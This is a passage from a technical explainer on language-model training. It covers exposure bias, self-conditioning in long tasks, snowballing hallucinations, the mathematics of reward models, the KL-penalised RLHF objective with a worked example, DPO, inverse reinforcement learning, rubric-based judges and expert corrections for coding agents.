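The error measures differ too. One of He and colleagues' measures is the total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the expert is certain that the next token is "Moon". If the model gives "Moon" a probability of 10%, the total variation distance is 0.9 and the KL divergence is 2.3. If the model gives it 0.1%, the distance is 0.999 and the divergence is 6.9. A model stuck in a loop gives almost no probability to anything but the repeated words, so the KL divergence becomes very large while the total variation distance increases only slightly.

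The choice of expert may matter most. He and colleagues trained their small model on its expert's own output. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, while its expert had further training on Wikipedia. As GPT-2's text drifted from encyclopedic style, it provided less and less basis for predicting encyclopedic words, though the expert presumably still assigned them higher probability. Some of the excess may therefore come from a difference in subject matter rather than from teacher forcing.

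Both groups also relied on an expert to judge text the expert would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found a problem with this in newer models, using Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the student. As answers got longer, the teachers' predictions on student-written text diverged further from their predictions on their own text. The student's predictions showed the same drift. This drift is weak evidence of accumulating error, since any two different texts have different likely next words.

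Researchers who train small models to imitate large ones still use the excess accumulated error, as in *DistillLens* (2026). *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applied it to models that handle images as well as text and reported that exposure bias persists. The metric suits this work better than it suited GPT-2, because here the large model is the expert that the small model is meant to copy.

### Repetition

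Early language models often got stuck in loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large a passage about unicorns in the Andes, and under beam search it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, even when the phrase is random. Exposure bias is supposed to cause this kind of error, where one mistake makes the next more likely.

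But Holtzman and colleagues blamed the decoding method. People mix predictable words with surprising ones, so searching for the most probable continuation produces text unlike human writing. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, requires no retraining. At each step it samples from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Plain sampling, by contrast, picks too many unlikely words, and the model then has trouble getting back to human-like text, which is close to the usual account of exposure bias.

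The table above fits this explanation badly if excess accumulated error measures quality. Nucleus sampling has more excess error than plain sampling, although Holtzman and colleagues judged it the best method overall in an evaluation that included human ratings. Arora and colleagues based their quality scores on repetition and vocabulary, measures that favour more random text. They considered the text generated at temperature 1.2 the most coherent, but their sample of it describes General Grant as under arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

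Repetitive training data may be a deeper cause. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted texts by how repetitive they were and trained a separate GPT-2 on each group. The more repetition in the data, the more the model produced, often over ten times as much as in the human text. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on different sets of instructions and answers:

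| Fine-tuning data | Repeated two-token sequences in the data | In the model's greedy output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15% |
| Instructions built from Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54% |

Both fine-tuned models learned by teacher forcing, but one repeated itself far less than the original model, while the other repeated itself slightly more. So developers can remove much of the repetition without closed-loop training.

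### Translation errors on unfamiliar text

Exposure bias and unfamiliar prompts are separate problems, but they can make each other worse. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on law, software, subtitles and the Koran. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." Such fluent but unrelated translations made up 33–35% of the output on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 1–2% on medical text.

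To see why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences. On unfamiliar subjects, it gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, because the model was relying on the preceding English words and making little use of the German. A bad start therefore did little to lower the probability of the words that followed.

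They then trained the models further on their own translations, scored by overlap with a reference. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another, while quality on medical text did not change. Wang and Sennrich concluded that exposure bias was "partially to blame". Even that may overstate its role, since the extra training changed the objective as well as the prefixes. Most of the hallucinations remained, and the simplest explanation is that medical text had taught the models too little about the new subjects. Wang and Sennrich also cite Wu and colleagues (2018), who argued that researchers overstate the role of spreading errors in translation, and that part of the problem is that later words in a sentence are harder to translate.

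### Hallucinations that snowball

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found cases where a chatbot's first word committed it to a falsehood. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline connections. Both models answered "Yes" or "No" straight away at least 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%.

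After a wrong answer, the models generated a false justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could recognize these claims as false, so the wrong answer already in the text must have contributed to them.

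Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake instead to the limited computation a transformer can do per token, which is too little to test a large number for primality in one step. When they asked the models to think step by step, the models answered every senator question correctly, and the error rates on the other two sets fell to at most 10% and 30%. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

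Zhang and colleagues suggest that the false justification arises because training teaches models to stay consistent with the text so far. People who answer "No" usually go on to defend that answer, so a model could learn to do the same from human text without any mismatch between training and use. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a related explanation, that a false statement strengthens learned associations with further false ones. OpenAI had already used RLHF on both models, and it did not prevent the problem.

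*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same pattern in long answers. Once 15% of the items in an answer were wrong, later items were correct only about half the time. Differences in question difficulty could explain that correlation, but when the researchers controlled the earlier text directly, its correctness still strongly affected what followed.

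### Self-conditioning in a running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task to separate this effect from other reasons models fail on long tasks. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total, which requires no outside knowledge or planning. If "alone" is 46, "adult" is 84 and "fault" is −19, the correct totals are 46, 130 and 111.

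A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. If a model wrongly writes 120 after "adult" and then writes 101 after "fault", the second turn is correct. A mistake therefore doesn't automatically lower turn accuracy on later turns. With a constant turn accuracy of 99%, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error.

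Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, so a small, constant error rate doesn't fully explain the mistakes.

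A model's accuracy may fall during a long conversation because of the length itself or because its earlier mistakes lead to more. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with doctored ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop since turn 1 had to come from length. They then raised the share of wrong answers while keeping the length the same, so any further drop had to come from the errors.

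Both effects appeared, but model size affected them differently. Larger models did better on turn 100 when the history was correct, and the largest ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect. But errors in the history lowered accuracy in every non-thinking model, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

They suggest that a model's earlier errors lead to more errors because of the same ability that lets it learn from examples in its prompt. A transcript full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone who adds badly, so its most likely continuation is another wrong total. Larger models are better at predicting that continuation, so size alone doesn't help.

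If this is right, self-conditioning differs from exposure bias in the strict sense. A perfect imitator of human writing would have no exposure bias, but it might still self-condition, because one mistake in human writing is also a sign that more will follow. More demonstrations of the same kind would not remove that pattern, but a reward for correct answers could, because it gives no credit for faithfully continuing a transcript that contains mistakes.

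The doctored histories probably overstate how much models' own errors harm them. Some contained far more errors than a good model would make, and those errors were artificial. He and colleagues' shuffled prefixes also did much more harm than the model's own text. The harm depends on the task too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could keep a simple written counter where the running sum fails. The counter only goes up by one each time, whereas each step of the sum needs a lookup and an addition. Sinha and colleagues found that models did each of these almost perfectly on its own, so the difficulty is in combining them while keeping track of the total.

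### Why thinking models were not affected

Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did not self-condition. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the transcript. Alternatively, the software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model works on each turn from scratch. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models never referred back to earlier answers. A model that adds up all the words again avoids its old mistakes without having learned to recover from them.

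Their other tests don't settle which explanation is right. Hiding older turns from Gemma3-12B, which had no such training, also improved its accuracy, which favours the second explanation. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning, but this test differed from the thinking models' set-up in both the training and the visible history, since the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, including its flaws. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled its context window, and barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models.

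Even if reinforcement learning is the cause, this would be weak evidence for RLHF. Developers train thinking models largely with verifiable rewards, which give no credit for a wrong total, even if it looks natural after the previous totals. A reward model fitted to human preferences might be less strict.

Thinking may not help on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models. Across eight reasoning tasks, performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts had errors similar in structure to those in the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. Harder problems may differ from simple sums because a model can easily redo a sum from the original numbers, whereas a failed attempt at a hard problem suggests an approach that may be hard to ignore.

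Commercial models vary in how reliably they keep a confident answer after such errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on each problem with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rank correlation was 0.73, so the model mostly did well on the same problems in both cases. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.13, so accuracy on a problem without the errors was a poor predictor of accuracy with them. These correlations reflect which problems are affected and don't measure how far average accuracy falls.

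### Long tasks and the chance to correct

A model's own mistakes have more time to mislead it when it works as an agent, using tools over many turns to carry out a task, than when it writes a short answer. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. However, they looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and an agent may do that simply because it can't find an alternative.

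*PivotOPD*, a 2026 study, tested that possibility by replaying failed runs. It located the first turn where each agent went wrong and let the same model continue from there, which succeeded 8.2% of the time. Drawing a new action at that turn didn't help, with a success rate of 6.9%. Since the agent had not gone off course before then, its own earlier errors can't easily explain the mistake. It seems to have lacked the skill rather than had bad luck. Forcing the correct action at another turn raised success to 17.2%, though the margins of error were wide.

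Agents do correct some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents finished the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 21% where they recovered from none, and 18% where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably have more recoveries and more successes, so recovery may not explain the whole difference. Even so, fixing most of the errors seems to help little if the remaining one blocks the task.

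Language models often fail to correct an error even when it has just occurred. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 191 transcripts containing a failed tool call. The version trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call in its next action 41% of the time, while the base version did so 27% of the time.

Models have more difficulty when nothing outside them signals an error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to correct this way. If the hypothesis is right, the problem could get worse as models improve.

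Hiding past errors worked in the running sum because a wrong total existed only in the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) addresses a case the earlier experiments didn't cover, where an error also has effects outside the transcript. If an agent deletes the wrong file and a developer removes the mistake from its history, the file is still missing, and the agent no longer has a record of why.

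## How does a reward model replace human labels during training?

Training a model on its own text requires feedback on that text, and people can't supply it fast enough. Each update changes what the model writes. If contractors grade a thousand of its explanations of the Moon landing and the model trains on those grades, it will then write different explanations that nobody has graded.

Stiennon and colleagues' summarising model wrote a million summaries in one training run. At a minute per summary, grading them all would take one person almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. More graders would shorten that, but training would still have to pause for grading after every batch. The larger of their two models trained on batches of 256 summaries, so it would have paused about 3,900 times. DAgger has the same problem because it needs an expert's correction for each new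 state the learner reaches.

Christiano and colleagues thought that having people supply rewards directly would take too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they used a reward model's predictions instead. People only need to compare answers. Between comparisons, the computer can sample answers, score them and update the policy thousands of times.

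### Collecting the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the SFT model and the human-written references. Contractors first wrote down their understanding of each summary without seeing the Reddit post, which exposed ambiguities. They then used a nine-point scale to show which summary they preferred and how confident they were.

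Contractors agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. On pairs that several people had judged, taking the majority view of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one judgement for most pairs, because that let them cover more pairs for the same money.

Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when comparing than when grading, though a grade out of ten seems to carry more information. On simulated robots, a reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from the true scores, whose scale varied a lot. In Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

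They also tried to learn more from each label by training several reward models at once and showing people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

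People supply only choices, so training has to infer the numbers. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$, with reward $r_1$, to answer $y_2$, with reward $r_2$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is one and the probability is 73%. A difference of two gives 88%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

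The prediction of which answer a person will prefer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their demonstrations. A positive score then roughly means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration. The meaning is rough because people only compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

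To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward model currently scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2. If the person chose the higher-scoring answer, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the gap the other way about 2.7 times as hard. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, the two pushes balance at a gap of exactly one.

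The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone picks the version of a summary with one fewer typo, the gap will be large even though the improvement is trivial. The model also assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, this implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but real people may not.

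People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time. This meant the predicted probability that a person would choose one option over another could never exceed 95%, however large the gap in predicted reward.

When contractors rank several answers, every pair in the ranking becomes a comparison. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all these pairs together, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

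Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by contractors left out of it. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. So on answers like those in the data, a reward model predicts a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would.

### The objective and its penalty

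With the reward model fixed, the policy trains to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is now a set of prompts without answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their main runs, and Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$.

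Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The penalty doesn't preserve all of the original model's abilities. InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests during reinforcement learning, and raising $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value didn't fully reverse the decline. Ouyang and colleagues had more success adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

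### An update worked through

Suppose the SFT model has only three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is one. The policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ into the objective for one prompt. It becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy can't change the first part, and the second part is at its best when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

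| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 with no new human labels.

The policy still writes A almost a fifth of the time because of the penalty. If it always wrote C, it would get the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39, which is less than the 0.70 it had before training. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is 1.03 for each of the three answers, so moving probability from one to another would not improve the total.

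The result depends heavily on $\beta$. C would rise from 0.20 to only 0.23 with $\beta = 10$, but to 0.80 with $\beta = 0.5$ and above 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$.

A real policy has far too many possible answers to list in such a table, so training approaches the optimum by sampling. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes that answer more likely if the score is above average and less likely if it is below. In the example, the average score starts at 0.7, so the first step lowers the probability of A and raises those of B and C. With a step size of one, the probabilities move on average from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28.

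The probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.35 but ends training at 0.29, even though its reward is always one. That reward is above average at first, but the average rises above it as the policy writes more of C. The same score can therefore raise a response's probability early in training and lower it later, which is one reason to keep drawing fresh samples.

The algorithm needs an estimate of the average score. PPO, as OpenAI used it, gets this from another network, which predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. A newer method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes RLHF using GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Without that penalty, the optimal policy in the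 example would write C every time, so how far the policy moves depends on how long training runs.

### How many labels this saves

The first three rows below are history, and the last describes a recent system.

| Work | Human judgements | What the policy produced in training |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions |
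| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | 1 million summaries per run |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4–9 answers to 33,207 prompts | 256,000 answers per run |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | About 46,000 comparisons, plus about 36,000 that language models constructed | About 820,000 answers |

The saving in human time was clearest in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, which made the two costs similar.

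The tasks also had built-in scores, hidden from the agent, so training on the reward model could be compared directly with training on the true score. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Atari results were mixed. On the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the true score with the same algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

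For language models, the ratio of policy outputs to human labels overstates the reward model's advantage, because each label covers more than one output. Stiennon and colleagues' policy wrote about 15 summaries for every human comparison, but each comparison covers two summaries. InstructGPT's rankings cover between 133,000 and 299,000 answers, so the contractors may have read more answers than the policy wrote in a training run.

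The reward model let OpenAI use the same human judgements repeatedly. OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of three sizes, each in two variants, which required scoring about 1.5 million answers, not counting experimental runs. The researchers also used its scores to choose between versions of the SFT model, and to pick the winner when two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for plain GPT-3.

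By 2025, some preference data came from language models instead of humans. For some of the extra preference pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade*, one language model rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten version. A weaker model answered the original prompt, and its answer was labeled the better one. Because the strong model's answer reads well but misses the original question, the reward model can't learn to reward polish alone. In other data sets, a language model chooses the better answer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a mix of about 796,000 samples from many sources, at least 45% of them labeled by GPT-4.

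The relative sizes of the reward model and the policy have also changed. OpenAI's reward model was smaller than the largest policy it graded, which had 175 billion parameters, because training a reward model of that size was unstable. The *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model has 72 billion parameters, five to nine times as many as the policies it grades. On a reward-model benchmark, accuracy rose from 92% with 7 billion parameters to 95% with 72 billion, and the smaller models were influenced more by style than by overall quality.

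### What a score leaves out

A reward model scores answers but doesn't supply better ones. In the example, the policy could learn to produce C more often because it already produced C a fifth of the time. If the reference probability of C had been zero, the formula for $\pi^*$ would have kept it at zero, however high its reward.

The reward model can also miss rare answers, because it scores an answer only if the policy produces it. InstructGPT's 256,000 training answers covered about 31,000 prompts, so the policy saw each prompt about eight times. In eight tries, an answer with a probability of 20% would appear at least once 83% of the time, but an answer with a probability of 1% would appear only 8% of the time. A demonstration shows the model the good answer immediately. Training on other prompts can still make a rare good answer more likely, because a policy that learns to explain volcanoes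 in short words will probably explain the Moon landing in shorter words too.

The reward model also adds no new information about what people prefer. Its million scores follow from the comparisons it trained on and what the underlying language model had already learned. If the contractors never compared a charming answer with a wrong date to a dull answer with the right one, the scores for such answers are extrapolation, and scoring more of them doesn't make the extrapolation more reliable. Getting new information requires people to judge more answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected comparisons throughout training, and found that labels gathered only at the start gave poor results.

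If the reward model adds nothing to the comparisons, developers might do without it. In the worked example, the gap between the rewards for C and A can be recovered from the final probabilities. The logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A, and the difference of two equals the gap between their rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that this removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. It also removes the fresh samples, so the policy no longer trains on its own text, which may be why training with a separate reward model can still give better results.

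### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations rather than comparisons to find a reward under which the best policy would behave like the demonstrators. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) formulates this for language models as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the current reward, and the outer problem is to adjust the reward so that the demonstrations are as likely as possible under that policy.

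If the inner policy has the same form as $\pi^*$ above, the direction of the outer adjustment is

$$\nabla_\phi\ell=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The reward goes up on what the demonstrators wrote and down on what the policy wrote.

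Suppose the demonstrators write A, B and C 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, while the policy starts at 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta$ and the step size both at one, the first adjustment lowers A's reward by 0.3, raises C's by 0.3 and leaves B's unchanged. The policy then moves to about 39%, 32% and 29%. It now writes B slightly too often, so the next adjustment must lower B's reward, but the old samples could not have shown this. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has to keep sampling from the policy to learn the reward, which takes a lot of compute with a large model.

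The adjustments stop when the policy matches the demonstrators' proportions, even if C is by far the best answer. If people compared the answers and preferred C to A, the gap in reward would depend on how reliably they preferred it, not on how often anyone writes C. A developer could still halve the penalty weight after the reward has been learned from demonstrations, which in this example would raise C from 50% to 77%. But that only favours answers the demonstrators wrote more often than the reference model did, and it improves the output only if those are the good ones.

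In RLHF, developers fit the reward model, freeze it, and then use it to train any number of policies. Inverse reinforcement learning lowers the reward for anything the policy starts to overproduce, but a frozen reward model lacks this safeguard and keeps rewarding outputs it wrongly scores highly until someone retrains it.

Several methods reduce the computation needed for resampling. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) describes one that samples once from the SFT model and once from the model before SFT, then trains a reward model to tell the two sets apart. The policy can then train on that fixed reward, as in RLHF. The demonstrations in those experiments came from GPT-4, so the target was another model's behaviour rather than a person's.

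Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, kept the policy's own samples but used a much smaller reward model. It uses a handful of measurable features of a whole response, and a light classifier learns which features separate demonstrations from the policy's text. They report improvements both for a base model that had skipped SFT and for a model that had already undergone it. The second result suggests that the model had not learned everything useful from the demonstrations during SFT. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) also reports gains over SFT from demonstrations alone, with a method that learns the reward and the policy together.

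### AI judges, rubrics and verifiable rewards

A reward model is one of several ways to score answers that nobody has read. Another is an AI judge, a general language model that receives the answers and instructions for grading them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, compares a judge with a trained reward model. For each training prompt, two to six people had annotated a pair of reference answers. The judge receives those annotations whenever it scores a new answer to the same prompt. The reward model learns from all the annotations beforehand and scores answers without access to them. The judge can therefore use what people said about that specific case, but it needs annotations for every training prompt.

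Both kinds of scorer in *PrivacyAlign* compare the policy's new answers in pairs, rating each pair on a scale from −2 to +2. An answer's reward is its average margin over the other answers in its group. This takes a lot of computing, since a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, whereas an ordinary reward model would need only eight scores.

A judge's verdict also depends on its instructions, which developers often write as a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for scoring them. The rubric Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their human graders gives a summary at most five out of seven for accuracy if it states anything that isn't in the post, however small. A language model can apply the same rule. For an explanation of the Moon landing, a rubric might give one point for the right year, one for using words a six-year-old knows, and one for mentioning that the astronauts came home. A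 rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's parameters, and a developer can correct it without collecting new comparisons. But the policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out, and the judge may still misapply the rules.

Verifiable rewards need neither a judge nor a model of preferences. Unlike a reward model, a unit test can add new information, because whether code works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of earlier code. According to the RLHF Book, the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates only to late 2024.

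*Nemotron-Cascade* uses each kind of reward in a separate training stage, starting with RLHF and then moving to verifiable rewards for instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. The researchers leave maths prompts out of the RLHF stage because the reward model scores maths answers less reliably than a checker does. When they included these prompts, the score on a maths competition fell by 2%.

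The two kinds of reward can also conflict. RLHF raised the 8-billion-parameter thinking model's score from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, where another language model judges the answers, but lowered it from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The researchers attributed part of the drop to overlap between the training and test prompts, and part to a conflict between what people like and what the instructions strictly require.

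Training on the instruction checker alone caused the opposite problem. If a prompt asks for a summary within 300 words, a badly written summary of 250 words passes the check and earns full marks. So the researchers combined the two scores for the thinking models. An answer that fails the check, such as a 301-word summary, gets zero however well written it is. An answer that passes gets one point plus up to one more, depending on how the reward model rates it against the other answers in its group. The badly written summary then earns a little over one point, and a well-written summary of the same length earns close to two.

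## Does training on the model's own samples help, and why?

RLHF models usually beat SFT models, but that alone is poor evidence about exposure bias, because RLHF changes the feedback as well as the text the model trains on. A fairer comparison keeps the feedback the same and changes only the source of the text. Researchers have run such comparisons using either an expert's demonstrations or preferences between finished answers as the feedback. Training on the model's own samples often does better, but it is less clear that correcting exposure bias is the reason.

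### Expert corrections for coding agents

DAgger takes too much of a human expert's time, but another language model can take the expert's place. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to agents that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns of reading files, editing code and running tests.

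The student starts each task, and a stronger model takes over at a random turn among the first 30 and works until the end. This expert receives the whole history in its own format, with no sign that another model produced it. The researchers keep the run if the final code passes the tests, and they train the student only on the expert's turns. In DAgger itself, the expert would suggest one action at a time while the student kept acting, so the tests couldn't show whether the expert's suggestions were good.

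In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then took over, found it and wrote a working fix. Recordings of the expert alone would rarely contain such a bad start.

The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already learned from 2,000 runs by the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, this student solved after further training.

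| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | about 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

When corrections replaced half of the demonstrations, with about the same number of runs, the student solved 23 more of the 500 problems, a relative improvement of 13%. A 7-billion-parameter student with a weaker expert improved by 14%. These gains are promising but not large compared with the noise. If the two scores were independent, the first gain, 4.6 percentage points, would be about one and a half standard errors.

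The student's own text was useful only as something to correct. When Lauffer and colleagues trained only on successful runs that the student had completed alone, the larger model got much worse and the smaller one barely changed. When they trained on the student's turns as well as the expert's, the larger model's score dropped from 40.0% to 31.8%. These results are evidence against training a model to copy its own successes, but not against reinforcement learning in general, which also learns from failures.

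Some evidence suggests that the corrections address exposure bias. The student's histories drifted from the expert's as runs went on, most sharply between turns 10 and 30. Corrections that started late also helped more than early ones, though only by eight problems.

But if the student had learned to recover from its own bad starts, it should also have got stuck less often. GPT-5 classified the failed runs, and about 9% of them had ended in a loop after training with corrections, the same as after training on 3,000 expert runs. Before either kind of training, the figure was about 12%. The corrections helped overall, but they had no visible advantage over the expert runs in reducing this kind of failure.

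### On-policy distillation

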